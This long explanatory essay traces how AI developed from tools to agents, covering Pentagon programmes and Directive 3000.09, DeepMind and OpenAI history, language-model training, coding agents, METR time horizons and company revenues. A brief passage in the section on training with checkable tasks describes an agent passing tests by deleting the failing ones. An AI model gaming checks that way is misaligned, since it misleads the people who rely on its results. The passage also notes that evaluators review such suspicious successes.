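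### AI Next and Project Maven

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The money covered new and existing programmes, so not all of it was additional. DARPA wanted AI that could explain its results, cope with unfamiliar situations and use common sense. It said such machines would function "more as colleagues than as tools". The campaign included work on automating security-clearance vetting and research on more reliable autonomous systems, and the $2 billion total covers both without a breakdown.

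The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven used machine vision to pick out vehicles, people and other objects for the analysts. Google worked on it at first but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. The data company Palantir later became the main contractor, and in 2024 it won a $480 million contract to extend the system.

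Maven informs people, so it is a tool. Its critics object that it can still speed up killing, because an analyst who receives many suggested targets an hour has little time to examine each one. Critics of Strategic Computing had made a similar point about missile warnings.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

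If an operator marks a rocket launcher on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering. A drone sent to patrol an area for two hours and attack any launcher it finds is an autonomous weapon.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice this means several things:

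- The developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- Operators must have training and controls that they can readily understand.
- Senior civilian and military officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services use them.

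The main exception to the senior review is for defences that a person supervises and can stop, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, where waiting for approval of each shot could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The directive therefore makes an agent slower and more expensive to develop than a tool, but only if the agent selects targets for a weapon. A robot supply truck or a program that reorders spare parts can be completely autonomous without this review. Officials decide in each case what level of judgment is "appropriate".

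### Contracts and budgets in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the most capable AI came from commercial laboratories, and the Pentagon was buying it from them. That summer its digital and AI office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each and $800 million in total. According to the official announcement, the work would develop "agentic AI workflows", or sequences of tasks that AI agents carry out.

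The department's AI strategy of January 2026 listed seven leading projects, which again included both kinds of system. One project, GenAI.mil, gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for drafting, summarising and searching. Another, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. A third is to produce agents for office work.

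The department and Anthropic soon disagreed over who could limit the use of these models. The department wanted to keep that choice for itself, with suppliers permitting any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current models were not reliable enough. In early 2026 the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

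In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Defense Department gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion was for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $1.2 billion for software that works across different systems, $0.7 billion for underwater vehicles and $0.2 billion for ground vehicles. These figures are comparable because they come from one request and use the same definitions. The department wanted to spend about 45 times as much on uncrewed aircraft as on uncrewed ground vehicles, a decade after Congress had hoped a third of ground combat vehicles would be uncrewed. The fiscal 2027 request was far larger, with about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone.

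Like the law of 2000, the aircraft category includes machines that people fly by remote control, so the total overstates spending on agents. No equivalent total exists for decision aids, because their costs are spread among programmes for intelligence, logistics and command. Even a complete figure would be hard to interpret, since the Pentagon could spend many times more on agents than on tools simply because aircraft cost more than software. An autonomous aircraft needs an airframe, an engine and often weapons, while a planning tool can run on computers that a headquarters already owns.

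## Investors back general agents and laboratories sell general tools, 2010–2022

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British game designer and neuroscientist, gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at a conference in San Francisco. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do any kind of intellectual work at least as well as a person. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel had said at the previous year's event that his greatest fear was that superhuman machines would take too long to arrive. That November, Hassabis founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised.

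Hassabis announced his goal before Thiel funded him, so the goal did not come from Thiel. Hassabis looked for a funder who already shared it. The title of the talk does not mention agents, but Legg (2014), in *From academia to industry*, recalled that the founders had wanted to create "artificial agents with general intelligence". Legg was speaking four years later, after Google had bought the company, but DeepMind's early research supports his account.

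### A program that learned to play Atari games

DeepMind first became widely known for a program that learned to play games on the Atari 2600, a home console launched in 1977. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it no rules or strategies. It received only the picture on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and a list of possible moves. It learned as follows:

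1. It shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey dots and combined the last four, which made the movement of objects visible.
2. A neural network took these pictures and produced a number for each possible move. The number estimated the future score after that move, with distant points counting for less than immediate ones.
3. The program usually chose the move with the highest number. At first it moved entirely at random, and even late in training it did so one time in ten, so that it could discover moves it had underrated.
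4. It stored what it had seen, what it had done, how the score had changed and what it saw next. Its memory held the most recent million of these records.
5. It drew 32 records at random and adjusted the network's connections to make its estimates fit them better.

The adjustment in step 5 allowed the program to give credit to moves that paid off much later. Suppose that the network values a move at 4. The move earns 1 point and leads to a screen from which the best available move is worth 5. If each step of delay reduces the value of a point to 0.9 of what it was, a better estimate for the first move is:

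1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

The program would therefore raise its estimate from 4 towards 5.5. Over millions of repetitions, it would also raise its estimates for the earlier moves that made a point possible. The random draw in step 5 mattered because successive screens are very similar, and a program that learned from them in order could get stuck repeating whatever it was doing at the time.

| Game | Program's average score | Expert human's score |
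|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The human scores are medians after about two hours of play. The program did worst at games that need a long-term strategy. Its designers used the same settings for every game except Space Invaders. The program normally chose a move on every fourth frame, but that interval made the game's blinking lasers invisible to it, so they had it choose on every third.

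By 2015 DeepMind had tested the method on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it beat earlier learning programs on 43 of them and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on over half. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2020 system that succeeded on 57 games.

DeepMind's Atari program was a fully autonomous agent, though only within simple video games. Its learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

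### Google buys DeepMind and covers its losses

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, while Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) reported more than $500 million. At the time, DeepMind's website advertised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and listed simulations, online shopping and games as the first commercial uses. It was not clear which of these Google wanted.

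The sale gave Google less control than a buyer normally gets. One of Hodson's anonymous sources described a contract that would put any AGI under the control of an ethics board, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not discuss the contract in detail. In 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis suggested a product for Google, an app that could carry out complex tasks such as planning a backpacking trip through Europe.

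DeepMind's filed accounts show how long Google was prepared to wait. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives losses of £302.2 million for 2017 and £470.2 million for 2018, when staff alone cost £398 million. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* adds a loss of £476.6 million for 2019. Together that makes:

302.2 + 470.2 + 476.6 = £1,249 million

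Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to help cover DeepMind's losses. DeepMind later reported profits of £102 million for 2021 and £61 million for 2022. These profits are weak evidence of demand for its work, because Google could make DeepMind profitable by paying it more. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists all the turnover for both years as payment for research from other companies in the same group.

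Google got some practical benefit from DeepMind. In 2016 DeepMind said its software had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by 40 per cent, though insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown. The software began as a tool that recommended settings to operators, but in 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly under the operators' supervision.

### What OpenAI's founders promised and received

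OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its backers included Thiel and Elon Musk, who had both invested in DeepMind, and Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity without needing to make a profit, but did not specify whether that intelligence would advise people or act for them.

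OpenAI also announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly 14 per cent of the pledge. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless".

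Musk also wanted some control over how OpenAI used his money. In a 2015 message quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, he told Altman that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Law360 puts his donations at $38 million.

Much of this correspondence became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission. The messages are good evidence of what people said at the time, but the two sides chose which ones to publish and removed parts of some. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

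### Game players and a robot hand

OpenAI's early research was mostly about agents. In June 2016 it published technical goals that included a household robot, a single agent that could play many different games, and an agent that could understand language.

A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent Musk a progress report, which OpenAI published during the lawsuit. The main project was a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for territory. Another was a robot hand that would learn to solve a Rubik's cube. Sutskever described "self-play", in which agents improve by competing with each other, as a key path to AGI. The opponents improve along with the agents, so the task never becomes too easy.

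In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI might create AGI within several years by running agents in "a competitive multiagent simulation" on far more powerful computers. His predictions for the next three years included convincing chatbots and a complete solution to robotics. The following month, OpenAI's program beat top players at a one-on-one version of Dota. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play OpenAI's credible path.

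OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made autonomy part of the goal by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires high autonomy as well as high generality, so read literally, it excludes a program that gives perfect advice on every subject but leaves all the work to people.

### Microsoft declines to pay for Dota

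Large Dota experiments needed much more computing than OpenAI could afford. From 2016 Microsoft sold it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). In August 2017 Altman asked for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to play Dota against full teams of five. He told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

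Microsoft's managers thought it would cost too much, and one of them, the senior scientist Eric Horvitz, also objected to the aim. He proposed to Brockman that they collaborate on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", a phrase very close to the one Engelbart used for his tools in 1962. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, Horvitz told colleagues in January 2018 that he had not sensed much interest. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes another line from the emails, "We don't want 'machines beating humans'".

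This is a rare case of a potential funder stating a preference for tools before the work changed. The preference had no visible effect because OpenAI could get support elsewhere. Google supplied the computing for the Dota project, and in April 2019 OpenAI's five agents beat the game's reigning world champions.

### The first billion dollars

Donations could not pay for experiments on this scale. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, so that investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an email that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and did not seem "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

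In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for another billion. It received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became its exclusive cloud provider. It could also effectively veto major decisions, such as a merger, because it had contributed 85 per cent of the investors' money. The public announcement was about AGI, but Microsoft's managers had more immediate concerns.

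The best evidence of Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI is an email of 12 June 2019 from its technology chief, Kevin Scott, which became a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and another Google laboratory competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same computing systems to build language models. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words, and by then Google was already using such models to improve its search engine. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

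Years later, Nadella testified that he and Scott had considered OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. The email partly supports this. Scott was impressed by language models, but the public passages mostly concern Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google and do not compare OpenAI's method with the alternatives. Much of the email remains secret.

### Predicting the next word

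A language model of this kind is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.25. If the next word in the training text is indeed "mat", the penalty for that prediction is:

−ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39

Training then adjusts the network slightly to make "mat" more likely in that context. If its probability rose to 0.5, the penalty would fall to about 0.69. OpenAI repeated this over about 300 billion tokens to train its 2020 model, GPT-3. To predict such varied text well, a network has to learn a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and even arithmetic.

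The trained language model writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. It then stops until somebody enters more text. The Atari program learned to choose moves for their effect on its future score, but a language model in training has no moves or score because the text it predicts already exists. Without further modification, the model produces an answer or a draft, and a person decides what to do with it.

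This describes how developers trained and used the models, not a permanent limit on them. A model can predict what a person with a goal would write next. It can also drive an agent if software treats some of the model's output as commands and feeds back the results, as later products that act for users showed. Next-word prediction was therefore close to technology push.

OpenAI had begun this work before Microsoft invested, and published the first GPT model in June 2018. That December, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI would consider its Dota research complete after one last tournament. He described plans for the robot hand and added that OpenAI was "also making fast progress on language" and might have "a good dialogue bot" the next year. The hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, but OpenAI later closed its robotics team. A co-founder explained in 2021 that progress was much faster in fields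 with plenty of data. Text was abundant, but a robot had to collect its data by moving things.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface that let other companies' programs send text to GPT-3 and receive text back. OpenAI did not specify a use, and customers built writing aids, search functions and game characters with it.

GitHub Copilot followed as a preview in June 2021 and went on general sale a year later for $10 a month. GitHub, which Microsoft owned, used an OpenAI model trained on computer code to suggest the next few lines while a programmer typed. The programmer could accept, edit or ignore them. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of the model solved 29 per cent of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt. This was good enough for suggestions, but an agent that had to complete a long job alone would have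 been hopeless at that level. Even if each step were 90 per cent reliable, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be only:

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued a text and did not necessarily respond to it. Given a question, it might add more questions, as if writing a quiz. OpenAI addressed this in three steps. First, people wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the model practised by trial and error, with the second network's prediction as its score. This last step was reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari program, but it scored the model on a single answer rather than on changing anything in the world.

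On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use a model trained in this way through a chat window. It reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's leaders had not expected such growth, and Altman called ChatGPT a "research preview" of existing technology. Two board members testified that they had no advance notice of the launch. By January 2023 OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and Altman told Nadella that it had turned away 50 million people. In February OpenAI began selling a paid version for $20 a month.

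A laboratory whose charter aimed at highly autonomous systems had thus become famous for a general tool.

### AlphaFold, a narrow tool from DeepMind

DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result, AlphaFold, was also a tool, and a narrow one. It predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, the smaller molecules that link into a chain and fold to form the protein. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years.

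AlphaFold gets one of its main clues from evolution, by comparing the protein with related ones in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network learned from known structures how to turn such clues into a position for every atom. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is, so biologists can see which parts to check in the laboratory.

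AlphaFold won an international prediction contest in December 2018, and a redesigned version won by a wide margin in 2020. By July 2022 DeepMind had put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online, free for anyone to use. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

No customer or investor appears to have asked DeepMind for a tool when it built AlphaFold. Hassabis had always wanted to apply AI to science, and biologists needed information, which a system could provide without acting. AlphaFold also learned from solved examples, unlike DeepMind's game-playing systems. DeepMind had the staff and computers because of its general aim and Google's money, but the nature of the problem led it to build a tool.

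### Did funders choose the tools?

The founders of both laboratories set their own goals, and the early investors backed them because they shared those goals. Thiel and Musk supported both laboratories. Such investors influenced AI by choosing which goals to fund, but there is little sign that they changed those goals. When Musk sought control of OpenAI in 2017, its other leaders refused.

Funders' influence on OpenAI's move to language is harder to judge. A better explanation for the move is that language models kept improving as OpenAI made them larger, and that people found them useful long before they were reliable. Microsoft's managers noticed this progress and paid to continue it. OpenAI badly needed money, and Brockman knew by early 2018 that Horvitz would have preferred work that extended human abilities. That could have encouraged OpenAI's leaders to put more effort into language,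 but no published message shows this, and in December 2018 Altman was still planning to mount two robot hands on two arms.

Microsoft affected how quickly OpenAI turned its models into products. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied work, wrote in her notes for 2022 that the goal people mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. She later testified that Altman had called this important for keeping Microsoft's investment, and the next round could be as much as $10 billion. The target did not require OpenAI to build tools, but tools were the products that worked well enough to sell, as they had been when Heilmeier demanded paying users in 1975.

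DeepMind is a rough comparison, because Google covered its losses for years without requiring it to find outside customers. It kept working on agents throughout this period. In 2019 its AlphaStar program reached the top rank at the strategy game StarCraft II, and in 2022 its Gato network could play Atari games, caption photographs and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato came much closer than ChatGPT to the founders' "artificial agents with general intelligence", but it was not good enough at most of its tasks for anyone to buy it.

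## Customers and investors pay for agents, 2023–2026

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by surrounding it with an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that runs a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools it may use, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with a command in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a command or the run reaches a limit on time or spending.

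The scaffold also determines much of the system's autonomy. The system is close to a tool if the scaffold requires the user to approve every command, but with the same model it is an agent if the scaffold stops only before a purchase.

### A coding task from start to finish

An online shop might offer free delivery on orders of £50 or more before discounts. A customer places a £60 order with a 20 per cent discount and complains about being charged for delivery, and a developer passes the complaint to a coding agent.

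1. The agent searches the shop's code for the word "delivery" and finds three files.
2. It opens the checkout file, where the program takes off the discount first, leaving £48, and then compares that total with £50.
3. It writes a test for a £60 order with the discount and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the cause.
4. It changes the program to compare the price before the discount and runs all 42 of the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an older one now fails because the gift-card code relied on the total that the agent changed.
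5. It reads the error message, restores the old total for gift cards and runs the tests again. All 42 pass.
6. It writes a summary. The developer reads the changed lines and accepts them.

The first version of GitHub Copilot could have helped only with the edit in step 4, after a programmer had found the right place to make it. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, planned every step in advance from hand-written descriptions of each action. A coding agent doesn't need these descriptions and can choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

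The mistake in step 4 did little harm because a test exposed it. Repairs like this matter most on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete fifty steps without an error in about 61 per cent of attempts:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 78 per cent:

0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.78

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

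The scaffold is fairly easy to write. Making the model reliable inside it takes much more work, and the laboratories did much of it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using a network that predicted which answers people would prefer, but for coding and mathematics, a computer can check the result directly.

Suppose a model attempts the delivery problem eight times and the tests pass twice. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training program subtracts that average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The program then adjusts the network to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to mark the individual steps, and the procedure can run on many thousands of tasks.

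Training depends on a good checker, because an agent could make every test pass by deleting the ones that fail, and training would then reward the deletion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has people review suspicious successes of this kind before it publishes a model's results.

### From Auto-GPT to Dots and Muse

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. It attracted enormous interest but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Investors were already funding agents. Adept, a company founded in 2022 to build a model that could operate ordinary office software, raised $350 million that month. It never had a widely used product, and in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff.

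The early commercial agents were unreliable too. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could look at a screen, move the cursor and type. It completed about 15 per cent of the tasks in a standard test of computer use, while people completed roughly 72 per cent. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, reached 38 per cent on the same test three months later.

| Date | Product | Work | Price |
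|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT | General | Free, but the user paid for the model |
| December 2024 | Devin, from the start-up Cognition | Coding | $500 a month |
| January 2025 | Operator, from OpenAI | Using websites | $200 a month |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, from Anthropic | Coding | By use at first |
| December 2026 | Dots, from OpenAI | Personal errands | $20 a month |

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts, and can start these tasks without being asked. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers on more expensive plans and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. The cheapest OpenAI plan with a personal agent therefore costs a tenth of what access to Operator cost less than two years earlier.

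Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some of those people may have tried Muse once and never let it buy or send anything.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely quoted measure of how much agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person.

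To find the horizon, METR pays software, machine learning and security specialists to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would have an 80 per cent chance on a 2-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 32-hour task. For a buyer who needs four successes in five, the relevant horizon is therefore 2 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third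 and was inconsistent on the rest.

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year:

2<sup>12 ÷ 3.6</sup> ≈ 10

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks in the November report.

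METR needed harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an increase in horizon from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released ten weeks apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second model was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March she thought such forecasts were much too conservative.

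Two outside checks suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

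### Shorter horizons in everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, half-remembered decisions and unwritten standards. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI has published figures on requests from its own researchers, which are closer to ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed the requests without human help.

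| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents here reached a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of roughly two hours or a little more, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The two figures are based on different models and different definitions of success, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between benchmark tasks and office work.

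Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap. At 80 per cent reliability, Naam compares a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with what agents achieved inside OpenAI and finds a ratio of 133, which would put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Much of that ratio comes from the projection. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from general benchmark scores, whereas the models METR tested reached a similar length at only 50 per cent reliability. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. The criticism is still useful to buyers, who should not expect agents to complete half of the day-long tasks they are given. Even so, the success rate of agents inside OpenAI on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

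### What the accounts show

Company accounts show how much customers pay, but give much less detail about what they pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The figures below come from two articles on the filings, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first quarter's revenue and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

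| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The company blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on buying computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than buying it under long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts that spending at about $5 billion.

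Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic had taken loans that lenders could exchange for shares, and that right became more valuable as the company did. The charge is of almost no use in judging whether selling agents is profitable.

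OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so its figures come from the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. The two companies' sales are also hard to compare. Axios reports that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full while OpenAI does not, and that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

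None of these totals separates chat, coding and other agents. The best product figure is for Claude Code. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches companies for investors, put its annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the business market for AI coding at 54 per cent. Anthropic had announced the same $2.5 billion in February 2026, when its total was running at $14 billion a year, so Claude Code then brought in about 18 per cent:

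2.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.18

Coding agents as a group must have brought Anthropic more than that, because other companies also build theirs on Claude and pay for the model. It may be impossible to separate agent revenue from the rest, because one Claude subscription covers both chat and Claude Code, and a business that pays for the model directly can use it both to answer questions and to run agents.

### What GitHub's $120,000 bought

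Buyers pay for agents mainly to save skilled labour, and the apparent saving can be large. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

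The $120,000 excludes the cost of human work. An engineer had to decide how to organise the new program, direct the agents, review their code and test it before customers used it. GitHub paid that engineer for the whole period, and the colleagues who helped had less time for other work. The agents probably also benefited from the old program and its tests, since they had a working example to imitate.

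Invented but realistic salaries give a rough idea of the difference this makes. Suppose that each engineer costs $250,000 a year and that five colleagues gave a quarter of their time. The lead engineer would then cost about $73,000 for three and a half months and the colleagues about $91,000 together:

120,000 + 73,000 + 91,000 = $284,000

A team of six would cost $1.5 million for one year or $3 million for two. On these assumptions, GitHub spent between a tenth and a fifth of the traditional price, including the human work. The estimate of one to two team-years comes from the person who led the project, at a company that sells coding agents, and nobody rewrote the program without agents for comparison. But unless that estimate was several times too high, using agents was still cheaper. The agents also let GitHub take on a job it might otherwise have put off indefinitely.

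### How often people delegate

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, gives some evidence of whether customers hand over their work or stay involved, which revenue does not show. Claude classifies a large sample of anonymised conversations by how the person and the model worked together. Delegation includes "directive" conversations, where the user hands over a whole task, and those where the user mainly reports errors back for Claude to fix. Working alongside Claude includes improving a draft together, learning about a subject and asking Claude to check one's own work.

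In August 2025 users delegated tasks to Claude in 49 per cent of conversations in its app and worked alongside it in 47 per cent. Directive conversations, a form of delegation, had risen from 27 to 39 per cent of the total in about eight months. By November 2025 working alongside Claude was again more common, at 52 per cent of conversations compared with 45 per cent for delegation. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude delegated far more, with delegation making up 77 per cent of their use in August 2025.

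These shares predate Dots and Muse, cover one company's customers and depend on Claude's judgement of what each user was doing. They also measure delegated thinking more than delegated action. A student who asks for a finished essay counts as delegating, though Claude has only written text, and the index cannot show whether the student rewrote it. The contrast between people and businesses is more reliable because it is large. When software sends the same kind of request a thousand times a day, nobody is present to discuss a draft.

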